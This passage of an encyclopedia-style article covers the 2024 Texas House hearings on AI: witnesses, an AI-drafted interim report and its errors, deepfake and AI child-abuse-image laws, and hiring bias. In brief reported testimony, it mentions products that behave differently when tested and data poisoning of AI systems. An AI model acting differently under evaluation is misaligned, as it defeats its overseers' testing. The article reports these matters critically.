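# The 2024 hearings of the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies

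## The committee, its two hearings and the record they left

The House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies was a temporary five-member committee of the Texas House of Representatives. In 2024 it held two public hearings on artificial intelligence (AI), on April 29 and October 1. Thirty-five people testified, including professors, physicians, bankers, state officials, an Army general, company representatives and advocates for consumers and workers.

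The Texas Legislature's regular sessions begin in January of odd-numbered years. Between sessions, a period Texans call the interim, committees study subjects for the next session. Dade Phelan, then Speaker of the House, created the select committee by proclamation on April 2, 2024, during the interim before the January 2025 session. In his announcement, which Northeast News carried in *Walle appointed to important A.I. Select Committee* (2024), Phelan said AI could improve many kinds of work but listed data privacy and cybersecurity among the concerns to settle first.

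The committee's *Interim Report* (2024) lists the four parts of Phelan's charge. The members were to examine how public and private actors use AI; determine its effect on sectors of society, including employment, health care, homeland and national security, and transportation; identify what responsible deployment requires; and recommend laws and regulations. Phelan wanted an initial report by May 16, about six weeks away. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake who had led the House on technology, chaired the committee. Texas Policy Research lists the other members as Republicans Jeff Leach and Angelia Orr and Democrats Oscar Longoria and Armando Walle.

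Texas also had a seven-member AI Advisory Council, which studied the AI that state agencies build, use or buy. The council operated under a 2023 act reproduced in AGORA's *Texas AI advisory council* (2023). The select committee's charge also covered private companies. Capriglione served on both bodies and co-chaired the council, as National Law Review noted.

Capriglione also gathered opinions outside the hearings. In January, before the committee existed, he had issued a request for information on AI regulation, which drew 47 responses from businesses, trade associations, consumer groups, nonprofits and academics. On May 14, fifteen days after the first hearing, he presented the outline of a general AI bill to interested parties. His slides, *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (Capriglione, 2024), list a first draft in the summer, a second in the fall and the filing of a bill in November. On that schedule,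 the first draft would have been in circulation before the second hearing began. This makes it hard to trace any provision of the eventual law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 (HB 149), to a particular witness, even though the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites testimony to the committee as part of the case for the bill.

### Who testified, and who did not

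The basic facts of both hearings come from the clerk's minutes and the *Witness List* for each day, April 29 and October 1 (Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies, 2024).

| | April 29, 2024 | October 1, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 hours 21 minutes | 5 hours 22 minutes |
| Topics | Background on AI; homeland and national security; elections; dangers of AI; cybersecurity; industry and advocacy perspectives | Unlicensed industries; licensed industries; transportation; health care; policy recommendations |
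| Witnesses | 12: four from nonprofit and advocacy groups, three professors, two government officials, one company, one trade association, one attorney speaking for himself | 23: seven from trade and professional associations, six from universities and their medical centers, three from companies, two from state agencies, one from a think tank, four on the list only as "Self" |
| Members present, per the minutes | All five | Capriglione, Leach, Orr |

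The sorting is rough in places. Shawn Main, for instance, spoke for both Vantage Bank and the Texas Bankers Association, and is counted here with the associations. The lists also do not separate people who gave "invited testimony" at the committee's request from members of the public who signed up to speak. The minutes show that the committee took public testimony on elections in April and on transportation and policy recommendations in October, but they do not name the speakers.

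In April the committee heard from Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF-Austin, a digital-rights group. The October witness list includes no consumer, worker or digital-rights organizations. Neither Democrat on the committee appears in the October minutes. This is probably not a clerical error, because the same clerk noted Leach's late arrival in April.

Neither witness list includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or any other leading AI laboratory. TechNet, a network of technology executives that sent a witness in April, may have spoken for some of them. X Corp., which testified in October, ran the social network X and was then a separate company from xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. So the members had no chance to ask the companies that build the largest models how they train or test them, or what they could disclose.

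The other gap is employment, which comes first among the sectors in Phelan's charge but is missing from the Texas House of Representatives' *Notice of Public Hearing* (2024) for October 1. That notice listed transportation, health care and the licensed and unlicensed industries. One April witness, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, discussed hiring, but as part of the panel comparing industry and advocacy views. The committee also held no ethics panel, although the House had invited written comments on ethics in its *Notice of Public Hearing* (2024) for April 29.

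The Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2024) for the April hearing contains only three comments across seven topics. Some groups sent testimony directly, including the Texas Conservative Coalition Research Institute (TCCRI, 2024), which is on neither hearing's witness list.

### Matthew Lease's introduction to AI

Matthew Lease, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin's School of Information, testified first, and his testimony contains most of the terms used in the hearings. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, gets the attention. Lease's example was a fabricated picture of the Dallas Cowboys celebrating a Super Bowl win in 2024. But he said most AI is mundane, such as traffic navigation, spam filters and film recommendations. People stop calling a technique AI once it works and becomes ordinary, so the meaning of the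 term keeps changing.

Lease sorted AI systems by how much of a decision they leave to the user. A system that predicts, such as a weather forecast, only supplies information. One that recommends, such as a shopping site, influences the user's choice but doesn't make it. One that decides, such as a spam filter or a self-driving car, acts without the user's approval. The category depends on how people use the software as much as on the software itself. A score that estimates whether a borrower will repay is a prediction when a loan officer weighs it against other facts, but it is in effect a decision when the bank rejects everyone below a cutoff.

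Lease's three categories bear on how a statute should define AI. The Texas definition at the time, from the 2023 act, covered systems that perceive an environment and act on it or imitate intelligent behavior, and that also learn from the effects of their earlier actions. Many commercial models stop learning once the developer releases them, so a lawyer could argue that the definition doesn't cover them. In its April report, the committee also included a newer definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This list contains Lease's three categories plus "content", which brings in generative AI.

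Lease then explained how these systems work. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by asking specialists such as doctors how they would decide in various situations and writing the answers down as if-then rules. The rules could not handle complex or nuanced cases. Twice in the field's history, inflated expectations were followed by an "AI winter", a collapse in interest and investment, and Lease thought another was possible. Machine learning later became the main approach. An algorithm finds patterns in a large set of examples, without people writing the rules, and uses those patterns to make predictions about new cases. Deep learning does this with neural networks, which process the data repeatedly and pick out increasingly complex features.

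AI systems that learn from examples also learn the flaws in those examples. "The world is a biased place," Lease told the committee, and the web data that developers train on is biased too. People add more bias when they label the examples, since labeling involves judgment. Some groups barely appear in the data. Rural areas with poor internet access leave fewer traces online, and a model with few examples of a population has little basis for being accurate about that population. Lease wanted developers to select diverse data carefully, rather than simply use more of it.

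Lease also described the "black box" problem, in which people, often including a system's developers, cannot easily see how the system reached its output. He suggested that legislatures could require companies to disclose the data they train on. This would help with bias, because outsiders could look for gaps in the sources, but it would do much less about the black box, because a list of sources does not explain why a particular applicant was rejected. For critical decisions, Lease recommended a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the output before it takes effect. He did not ask for perfection. He said self-driving cars will always crash sometimes, and the question is when they will crash less often than people do.

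### How far to trust the April report

Capriglione opened the April hearing with cloned voices of the members delivering their opening remarks from an AI-written script. According to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers turn to AI to write report on AI*, he had not warned his colleagues and had taken the words from their legislative websites. The minutes record this only as "Chair made opening remarks." KENS 5's *Texas lawmakers studying the impact of artificial intelligence hold first hearing* quoted a line from the imitation Capriglione that begins "Artificial intelligence is transforming our world". That line reappears almost word for word as the first sentence of the report's chapter on the background of AI.

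The committee had seventeen days to turn five and a half hours of talk into a report, and it used AI to help. According to the disclaimer near the front of the report, staff ran the hearing's audio through a transcription service and gave the text to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), which summarized the testimony, proposed a table of contents and picked out quotations and recommendations. People then researched, edited and proofread. Capriglione told Pluribus News that the first draft was "a little clunky" and took the clerk days to edit, with much of that time spent checking the quotations and recommendations. He still thought that because the software "never got tired", it had caught more of the hearing than his staff might have.

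The committee's report is 50 pages long and by far the fullest account of either hearing. In the introduction, the committee warned that including a recommendation does not mean endorsing it. In the conclusion, it urged the full House to seriously consider "many of" the recommendations but did not identify which ones, so readers cannot safely treat any proposal in the report as the committee's own position.

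The staff also mixed their own research into the summaries. The chapter on Lease contains a twelve-item list of risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a passage on grocery chains' use of AI with a footnote to a website about AI tools. Readers can't tell from the text whether Lease mentioned either. The direct quotations are more reliable, since those are what the clerk checked.

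The report's legal and technical statements need checking against other sources. For example, according to its section on the testimony of Andrew Cates, a campaign lawyer, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) made political robocalls illegal after an AI robocall involving a presidential candidate. The agency was actually the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which released its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), on February 8, 2024. The ruling followed calls to New Hampshire primary voters in an AI-generated voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024), a law firm's summary.

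The report names the wrong agency and also misdescribes the ruling, which was not specific to political robocalls. The FCC held that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law on unwanted calls. Calls with artificial voices are lawful within limits, as the law firm Wiley pointed out the next day in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), so the ruling restricted AI-voice calls but did not ban them outright. The committee had some excuse for reporting a ban, because the FCC had announced in the headline of its own press release, FCC (2024), that such voices were now illegal. The FEC voted in September 2024 not to open a rulemaking on AI in campaign advertisements, as its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) records. A Texas legislator who relied on the report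 would have wrongly thought that federal election regulators had acted. Only the hearing video could settle whether Cates misspoke, the software misheard or an editor expanded the wrong abbreviation.

The second passage concerns "the bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into AI, but that general methods which exploit more computing power repeatedly outperform those attempts. The report summarizes this accurately, largely in Sutton's own words, but gives the phrase other meanings just before and just after the summary. Before it, the phrase refers to a "collapse of AI" caused by people being able to use the technology with little training. After it, in connection with a remark about artists, lawyers and teachers by Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, the bitter lesson is that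 AI will replace their jobs.

One could extend Sutton's lesson to jobs by arguing that if general learning systems overtake hand-built expertise in AI research, they may overtake paid expertise elsewhere. Hansen may have made that argument, but the report does not contain it. The report also misses that Lease had given the members a good example of Sutton's lesson that same morning, when he described how machine learning displaced expert systems. Capriglione told Pluribus News about "context that was lacking" in the AI's draft, and this looks like a case that the editing did not fix.

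### The October hearing

There is no comparable record of the October 1 hearing, even one with errors. The minutes give the order of the panels and the times, but no testimony. In its April report, the committee promised further hearings and reports, and Phelan's charge allowed more reports as needed, but no second report appears to have followed. Capriglione told Pluribus News in the spring that he was unsure whether he would use AI on a later report.

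Apart from the House's own video, the surviving record consists of what witnesses chose to keep: written testimony, accounts on their organizations' websites, and clips such as the one the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) posted of its witness Zach Whiting. This material reliably shows the position a witness wanted on the record, but it seldom includes the members' questions or the answers that went badly. It also favors organizations with a communications staff, which the four people who appear on the October list only as "Self" did not have.

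## Deepfakes, elections and crime: how far should the law reach?

Two witnesses at the April hearing asked for broader criminal laws against AI fakes. Lieutenant Steven Stone of the Texas Department of Public Safety wanted prosecutors to be able to bring charges over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse even when no real child appears in them. Andrew Cates, the campaign lawyer, wanted a wider ban and heavier penalties for election deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, audio or images of a person made with AI. Other witnesses preferred labels, lawsuits and ordinary security, and Kevin Welch of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin worried that new criminal laws would cover parody. In 2025 the Legislature enacted most of what Stone asked for but none of Cates's proposals.

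### Abuse images with no real child

Stone, who works on cybercrime and digital forensics, said AI already helps police identify victims by picking out objects in the background of photos and videos. He saw a problem with section 43.26 of the Penal Code, the state's child pornography law. The committee printed the relevant passage next to his testimony in its May 2024 interim report.

The section already mentioned AI. It covered computer-generated material depicting a child only if the child was "recognizable as an actual person" by face, likeness or another feature such as a birthmark, and someone had used an image of the same child as a minor to create or alter the material.

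An AI-altered photograph of a real classmate meets both conditions, because people who know the classmate can recognize the face and the photograph was used to make the image. A picture generated from a written description meets neither. It shows no actual person whom anyone could recognize, so there is also no recognizable child whose picture could have been used to make it. A prosecutor might reply that the generator learned from photographs of real children, so their images were "used in creating" the new one. Even if a court accepted this, the picture would still fail the first condition, and the statute joined the two with "and". The ordinary offense of possessing images of a real child didn't cover such a picture either, because it applied to a child who was under 18 when the image was made.

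"With AI technology today, we may never know who that victim is," Stone told the committee. He thought the content of the image should be enough for a charge. The best argument for his position is that if investigators cannot tell whether the child in a realistic image exists, a defendant can benefit from the doubt even when someone did abuse a real child.

The evidence printed with Stone's testimony is weaker than his argument. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the national reporting line, received 4,700 reports in 2023 about sexual exploitation material related to generative AI, but that figure does not separate altered photographs from wholly generated ones. The interim report also describes two criminal cases from November 2023, one involving a North Carolina psychiatrist who had altered pictures of actual minors and the other a Pittsburgh man who possessed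 pictures with the faces of child actors. Both cases involved real, recognizable children, so they don't illustrate the gap that Stone described.

No witness in the interim report argued against him, but there is a serious constitutional objection. The usual reason for punishing even private possession of child pornography is that making it harms a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors, largely because their production had no victim. Legislatures have more room to restrict obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect, but since 1969 the Court has protected private possession of it at home, except for images of real children.

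In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 20* created an offense, section 43.235, for possessing, viewing or promoting obscene material that appears to show a child under 18. It applies whether the image shows an actual child, a cartoon or an AI creation. The same section makes it a crime to use a real child's image with the intent to train an AI model to produce child pornography. A first offense is a state jail felony, the lowest grade of felony in Texas, and earlier convictions raise the grade. No member of either chamber voted against the bill, which took effect on September 1.

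The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1621*, which passed the same month, rewrote section 43.26 itself. It added the "computer-generated child", a software-made depiction that a reasonable person would find virtually indistinguishable from a real minor. This offense does not require obscenity, so it is closer to the federal ban that the Supreme Court rejected and probably easier to challenge. For images of real children, the state need not prove the child's identity. Courts are to presume that the child is real unless the defendant rebuts that presumption.

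Stone's testimony had combined two problems that the bill treats separately: police may not know who a victim is, or there may be no victim. Dropping the need to identify the child is easy to defend, since prosecutors can bring a murder charge without knowing the victim's name. Punishing someone for an image when no child exists needs a different justification, such as the difficulty of telling real images from generated ones, and courts have resisted allowing punishment in such cases.

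### The 2019 election law and the case for a felony

Texas banned some political deepfakes in 2019 with Senate Bill 751, which became part of section 255.004 of the Election Code. The law makes it a crime to publish or distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It defines a deepfake as a video, made with intent to deceive, that appears to show a real person doing something they did not do (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*). The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000.

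Cates told the committee that this law had not kept up with the technology. It covers only video, so neither a fabricated photograph nor a robocall like the one that imitated President Biden in New Hampshire would violate it. He proposed adding photographs, speech, other audio and text. He also wanted to make violations a third-degree felony, punishable by two to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, and pointed out that Texas already punishes illegal corporate campaign contributions severely.

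Campaign spending supports his view of the fine. Shamy (2026) reported in *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* that advertisers had spent at least $500 million on the US Senate race in Texas by late October 2026. Unlike a year in jail, a $4,000 fine is trivial next to that amount.

Audio and photographs are natural additions to a ban on deepfake video, since a cloned voice can deceive in the same way as a video. Adding text would be a much bigger step. Campaigns can already make up quotations without AI, so a ban on deceptive AI text would make the crime depend largely on which tool the writer used.

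US authorities had refused copyright for AI output because no human had authored it, so Cates also wondered whether Texas laws that forbid a "person" to produce political advertising without a disclaimer would apply to an AI-made ad. They probably would. An election offense depends on who acted, and someone who orders a video and publishes it has acted, even if they did not contribute the creative expression that copyright requires.

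Cates expected the law to face a First Amendment challenge and wanted it to exempt parody. He thought the state's interest in protecting elections from misleading ads was "fairly obvious". But a court would also consider how large the danger is.

### Did deepfakes sway voters?

Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, was the committee's main witness on whether deepfakes affect elections, and his answer was "We don't really know". He showed the members a nonstop simulated debate between AI versions of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, based on viewers' comments. He also demonstrated Civox, an AI campaign volunteer that talks to voters, whose makers kept its voice robotic so that people would know it was an AI. But he said that millions of deepfakes could exist without having changed a single vote. He said they were rare in what an average person read and watched, partly because platforms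 such as Facebook had cut back on political content, and that social media companies still controlled how widely a fake spread.

Persily worried more about people ceasing to believe true things. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can dismiss it as AI, which researchers call the "liar's dividend." Persily told the committee that people were getting better at spotting false information but worse at recognizing true information. If he was right, loud warnings about deepfakes could add to people's doubts about true information.

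Dade Phelan, who created the committee as Speaker, later gave an example from his own 2024 primary. Trump had endorsed his opponent, and Phelan said some voters "did not believe it was real", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Political ad transparency bill passes Texas House*. This is an anecdote from a politician promoting his own bill, but it is unusual because the doubt would have helped him, and because voters doubted a real endorsement without anyone having to lie to them.

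By 2026 AI ads were no longer rare in Texas. Shamy describes ads showing Senator John Cornyn dancing with Representative Jasmine Crockett, Attorney General Ken Paxton driving to a "Love Shack", and the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico singing in a dress. A consulting firm said it took one day to make one of Cornyn's primary ads, in which an opponent parades a small dog. Persily and Lucas Hansen of CivAI had correctly told the committee that AI would make such material cheap to produce.

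These ads can do harm even though most of them ridicule an opponent and few viewers would take them for news footage. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, points out in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that an ad's emotional effect can persist even when viewers know it is synthetic. Persily told Axios that his main concern was still that people would dismiss real material. KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026) describes research which found that people dislike AI political ads but are prone to believe that humans made them.

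A voter who is wrong about how an ad was made does not necessarily vote differently because of it. Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told PolitiFact about six months before the 2026 midterms that AI content would play a bigger role than in 2024, but that its impact "remains to be seen". This evidence is too thin to justify a felony on the ground that deepfakes decide elections, but it does not rule out an effect in a small race. Hansen warned the committee that manipulation could be "hyper-localized", and a few dozen votes can decide a city council seat, far too few for a national survey to detect.

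### Parody and the courts

Welch asked the committee to focus on harms AI was already causing and not to criminalize parody or impersonation. Four months later, between the two hearings, the state's highest criminal court issued a decision that supported his warning.

Judge McClure (2024) wrote the majority opinion in *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford*, in which the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals struck down subsection (b) of section 255.004. That subsection, which is near the deepfake ban, made it a crime to represent that a campaign message came from a source other than its "true source". Prosecutors had charged Stafford, a Democratic activist, over text messages that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign.

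A law that restricts political speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling state interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. McClure accepted that Texas has a compelling interest in preventing dishonesty that harms elections, but the subsection was not the least restrictive means of doing so. It covered true statements as well as false ones, did not require that the deception be material, and could reach parody and pen names. Another section already banned misrepresenting one's identity in campaign messages. McClure wrote that citizens should not have to depend on the "sense of humor, kindness, or leniency of prosecutors". In a concurring opinion, Presiding Judge Keller (2024) noted that publishing the Federalist Papers under the name "Publius" could have led to prosecution under such a law.

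The ruling did not affect subsection (d), the deepfake ban, which has some advantages over the neighboring subsection. It applies only to depictions of things that did not happen, requires an intent to deceive, and is limited to the last weeks of a campaign, when a candidate may not have time to answer a fake. National Law Review predicted that it would survive a challenge, in an analysis that cites Cates's testimony. But it contains the same phrase about influencing an election that McClure found too broad, and its definition also lacks a materiality requirement. A parodist would have to persuade a prosecutor or jury that the depiction was meant as a joke.

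Cates's proposed expansion would be harder to defend. A 2025 bill, HB 556, covered AI-made pictures, audio, video and text in much the way he had suggested. FIRE, a free-speech organization, argued that after *Stafford* it was difficult to imagine that bill surviving in court. Federal judges have since struck down a California law on deceptive election content, in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025), and Hawaii's law, in January 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Neither decision binds a Texas court, and both laws differed from the Texas one, but the rulings are a reason to be less confident than National Law Review was.

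A complaint in September 2026 showed how open the Texas law is to dispute. Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, complained to the Travis County Sheriff's Office about two AI-generated videos of her made by the campaign of Dan Patrick, the Republican incumbent. A Patrick spokesman told reporters that the videos were obvious parody and that the campaign had not published them within 30 days of the election. Goodwin argued that early voting would begin on October 19 and that mail ballots would go out soon. She filed on September 19, exactly 30 days before early voting but 45 days before Election Day. The campaign's deadline argument holds if "election" means Election Day, which is the more natural reading. Under that reading, however, the ban begins only about two weeks before early voting, when many Texans cast their ballots.

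### Labels, lawsuits and higher costs

Hansen said that scammers and foreign governments that meddle in elections are in effect running a small business, and that AI has cut their costs. He showed the committee a phishing email tailored to its chairman, Capriglione, with details from his LinkedIn page, a fake news article, fabricated photographs of a person based on one real picture, and a voice cloned from a YouTube video. Stone had described scammers using the same voice technology to imitate a victim's relatives. Foreign operations also used to need people who could write and speak fluent English, but AI removes that constraint.

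Hansen did not think anyone could solve the problem completely, so he looked for measures that would make abuse slower or more expensive. People can defeat a watermark, a signal in an image that marks it as AI-made, but doing so takes time. He also wanted platforms to label AI content and the law to hold people liable for making deepfakes of others without consent. He generally preferred civil suits to prosecution because criminal penalties might be too severe and malicious intent is hard to prove. The difficulty of proving intent is a good objection to the felony Cates favored, since a longer sentence doesn't make intent easier to prove. Neither civil suits nor prosecution would do much against foreign operators whom Texas courts cannot reach, so the technical measures matter more against them.

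Labels had the broadest support. Persily endorsed them despite his doubts about the size of the threat, and he also recommended banning deepfakes in candidate advertising, according to the interim report. In 2025 Phelan took up the idea of labels in HB 366, which would have required candidates, officeholders and political committees to disclose altered media in their advertising, with a $100 spending threshold. The Texas Ethics Commission would have set the notice's size, font and color. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), Phelan compared the notice to the existing "paid for by" line, and the bill exempted broadcasters, internet providers and minor edits such as changes in brightness.

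The bill's weak point was its penalty, which would have made a missing label a Class A misdemeanor, the same grade as a deceptive deepfake under the 2019 law. Representative Andy Hopper, a Republican, said the government should not be a "nanny state police force", as The Texas Tribune's *With AI on the rise, Texas House passes bill requiring more transparency* (2025) reported, and other opponents feared that people could go to jail over memes. That fear was overstated, since the text covered campaigns and officials more than ordinary people who share jokes, but a civil fine would have addressed most of it. The House passed the bill by 102 to 40, but it stalled in the Senate and never became law, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Other proposals to end the 30-day limit and let candidates sue to block misleading ads also failed, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose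 limits of Texas election law*.

HB 366 might not have achieved much. One of Paxton's 2026 ads carried an AI disclaimer, which no law required, but the Dallas Observer described it as tiny white text in the final seconds. The Ethics Commission could have fixed that with rules on size. It could have done little about O'Connor's concern that an ad can work on viewers who know it is fake. It also could have done little about the liar's dividend, because a label on one video does not prove that an unlabeled recording is real. The California judge objected to that state's law partly because it compelled speech, but a duty limited to campaigns' own advertising would be easier to defend than California's, which applied to people sharing content on social media.

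### Threats that deepfake laws miss

Samuel Derheimer, representing the Austin voting-system maker Hart InterCivic, said the company does not use AI to develop its systems because the risks outweigh the benefits. He also said the systems used in Texas reject unauthorized software and cannot connect to the internet. A vendor has an obvious interest in saying this, but his account matched a Department of Homeland Security forecast that attackers in 2024 would use false information to target election offices, officials and procedures rather than attack voting machines.

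The 2019 law is a poor fit for that threat because it covers only videos that appear to depict a real person. A cloned voice announcing that a polling place has closed is audio, and a false notice about voting hours may not depict anyone. Derheimer recommended stronger login security, care with officials' personal information, and a written policy on which falsehoods to answer, because there may be too many to answer.

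Drew Hamilton, who directs the cybersecurity center at Texas A&M University, described "data poisoning", in which an attacker makes an AI system produce wrong results by inserting false records into the data it learns from or changing correct ones. Texas A&M uses AI to process environmental data for farming, and Hamilton said corrupted readings could lead to bad decisions about crops. The same weakness could affect power grids and refineries. Hamilton also said he had asked ChatGPT about AI and cybersecurity and kept getting answers about climate change. The interim report presents this as a case of poisoned data, but an answer on the wrong subject can have many causes, and nothing in the account points to tampering.

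Hamilton said AI also helps defenders. The controllers that run utility equipment are simple devices, and AI can quickly detect when one behaves abnormally, although a wrong automatic response could cause damage. Attackers use AI to alter malware so that it escapes detection and to impersonate people whom employees trust. Impersonation works better when the attacker knows a lot about the target. Hamilton recalled the theft of federal personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, which still exposes government employees years later, and he asked the committee to restrict the resale of consumer data.

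## Discrimination, privacy and competitiveness: what duties should companies have?

After earlier testimony about scammers and deepfake makers, the last panel of the April hearing dealt mostly with companies that may do harm without meaning to, such as an employer whose software turns away qualified women. Renzo Soto of TechNet spoke for industry. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin spoke for consumers, workers and internet users.

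Soto agreed with Brookman that chatbots should identify themselves, and he accepted rules for high-risk uses of AI, meaning decisions with serious effects on a person, such as hiring or lending. The two sides disagreed over a company's duties to the people it turns down. In 2025 Texas enacted a law, HB 149, that requires less of private companies than a leading software trade association had said it would support.

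### The industry case

Soto told members that AI could ease staff shortages in health care, help diagnose disease and predict crop yields. According to the committee's interim report, he wanted narrow restrictions on specific high-risk uses and said existing law already offers ways to pursue malicious actors. He preferred a single federal framework, but wanted state laws to be compatible with each other until Congress passed one.

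When the committee asked about liability for harm, Soto recommended rigorous testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and independent audits. These measures could prevent some failures, but they don't settle who is liable when other failures cause harm.

BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Workday, had sent Capriglione a more detailed proposal on March 15, before the committee existed. The proposal counted a system as high-risk if it determines whether someone is eligible for things like housing, employment, credit or insurance. Companies that build or use such systems would carry out impact assessments to identify what could go wrong, estimate the harm and record what they have done about it.

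Unlike Soto, BSA opposed outside audits, at least as a legal requirement. It argued that no body certifies AI auditors and there is no agreed standard for what they should measure, so companies would pick both the auditor and the benchmark. That is a real problem, but a company that assesses itself also picks the benchmark, and has more reason than an outsider to pick an easy one.

BSA also submitted written testimony for the October 1 hearing, although it is not on the witness list. In its summary, BSA (2024) asks for "thoughtful, clear guardrails" without naming any. In slides prepared two weeks earlier for Colorado's AI task force, BSA (2024) is more specific, praising Colorado's new AI law for requiring impact assessments and risk management programs and for letting only the attorney general enforce it.

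Conservative groups were divided. In written testimony in April, TCCRI reviewed early attempts to regulate AI and offered advice on drafting legislation. It later described its general approach as "wait and see" in *Disruptive Technology in Elections* (2026), its testimony to another committee. Zach Whiting of the Texas Public Policy Foundation told the select committee in October that Texas needed "responsible guardrails". The next month, *Promise and Peril* (Whiting and Dunmoyer, 2024) called for light-touch state legislation because the federal government had not acted.

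The committee's witness list gives only the names and panels of three other October witnesses. Ben Bhatti of the Texas AI Association spoke on policy recommendations, and Wifredo Fernandez of X Corp. and Eyal Darmon of Accenture spoke on unlicensed industries.

### The advocates' case

Brookman, whose employer has tested consumer products for almost 90 years, said AI is harder to test than a toaster because the same input can produce different results each time, so one good result proves little. He said companies can also interfere with testing, and cited Facebook and Uber as companies that had manipulated their systems to escape scrutiny. He wanted the law to protect whistleblowers, stop companies from threatening independent researchers, and treat it as deceptive for a product to behave differently when tested.

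Brookman also wanted companies to tell people when AI affects a significant decision about them, and to audit their systems for bias, possibly in public. He thought people should be able to opt out of such decisions or appeal them, as they can dispute errors under credit reporting law, but acknowledged that it was unclear how an opt-out would work.

Scherer, who works on workers' rights, said AI hiring tools often reinforce existing biases and also pick poor employees. If he was right that they pick poor employees, employers have their own reason to be careful with them. He wanted people who apply for jobs, mortgages, apartments or college places to know that AI is involved, what it measures and how it contributes to the decision. He also wanted rejected applicants to get an explanation of the factors. "Don't fetishize innovation," he told the members, saying innovation is good only when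 it benefits consumers and workers.

Welch asked the committee to focus on harms that were already happening, such as those in criminal justice and the job market, rather than speculative ones. He criticized opaque software that sets rents and scoring systems that rank people by their social and economic circumstances. Four months later, the US Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. The case supports Soto's view that old laws can apply to new technology, but bringing it required an agency with the power to demand internal records.

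### The applicant named Jared

The interim report contains one detailed example of biased hiring software. According to the report, Brookman said that an audit found an Amazon algorithm favored applicants named Jared and those who mentioned playing lacrosse, and that Amazon then discontinued it.

This appears to merge two cases that became public in 2018. Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool had learned from résumés that came mostly from men. In the other case, Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer, told Quartz about a client that was considering a résumé screener. An audit found that the screener's two strongest predictors of good performance were the name Jared and high school lacrosse, and the client decided not to use it. Whoever wrote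 the committee's summary may have combined the two cases, or Brookman may have done so himself.

Amazon's tool preferred men although nobody had programmed it to, which illustrates Matthew Lease's point that systems learn the flaws in their data. Girouard's case is better evidence for audits, because the buyer found the problem before the software rejected anyone.

### What happens to a rejected applicant

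Suppose a woman applies to be a warehouse supervisor at a large Dallas company. The company has bought software that scores résumés by their similarity to those of past hires, who were mostly men. Of the 200 men and 200 women who apply, the software passes 60 men and 30 women to a recruiter. She gets an automatic rejection.

She may already have a legal claim. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), federal employment law has covered disparate impact, which means a worse outcome for a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. The Texas Labor Code has a similar rule. The women's pass rate of 15 percent is half the men's 30 percent, and federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. The company would probably have to show that the score is job-related and necessary for the business.

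So Soto had a good argument that existing law covers this kind of harm. But the rejected applicant has only an email, and she doesn't know that software made the decision or that it passed men at twice the rate of women. Federal agencies have also been less likely to find out for her since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give disparate impact cases low priority.

Under Scherer's rules, the applicant would know that software had scored her and which factors counted against her, such as a gap in employment. That might prompt her to consult a lawyer, but only an audit like the one Brookman proposed would reveal the pass rates for men and women. An appeal would help if the software had misread her résumé, but less so if the reviewer trusted the score. And if the model is the kind of black box Lease described, the company may not be able to explain its decision accurately.

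Under BSA's rules, the company and its vendor would have to assess the software. A competent assessment would catch the gap before she applied, which would be better for her than suing afterwards. But BSA's letter did not propose that companies tell applicants anything. If the assessment was careless, or the company ignored it, she would be no better off than under existing law.

The letter is more useful on who should bear the duty. The developer, which built the software, knows what data it was trained on, and the deployer, which uses it on people, sees the results and any complaints. If the developer supplied the scoring method and the employer supplied the past résumés, neither could reliably find this bias alone. Courts are also considering who is responsible. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue discrimination claims against Workday,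 a BSA member, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening software.

### From HB 1709 to HB 149

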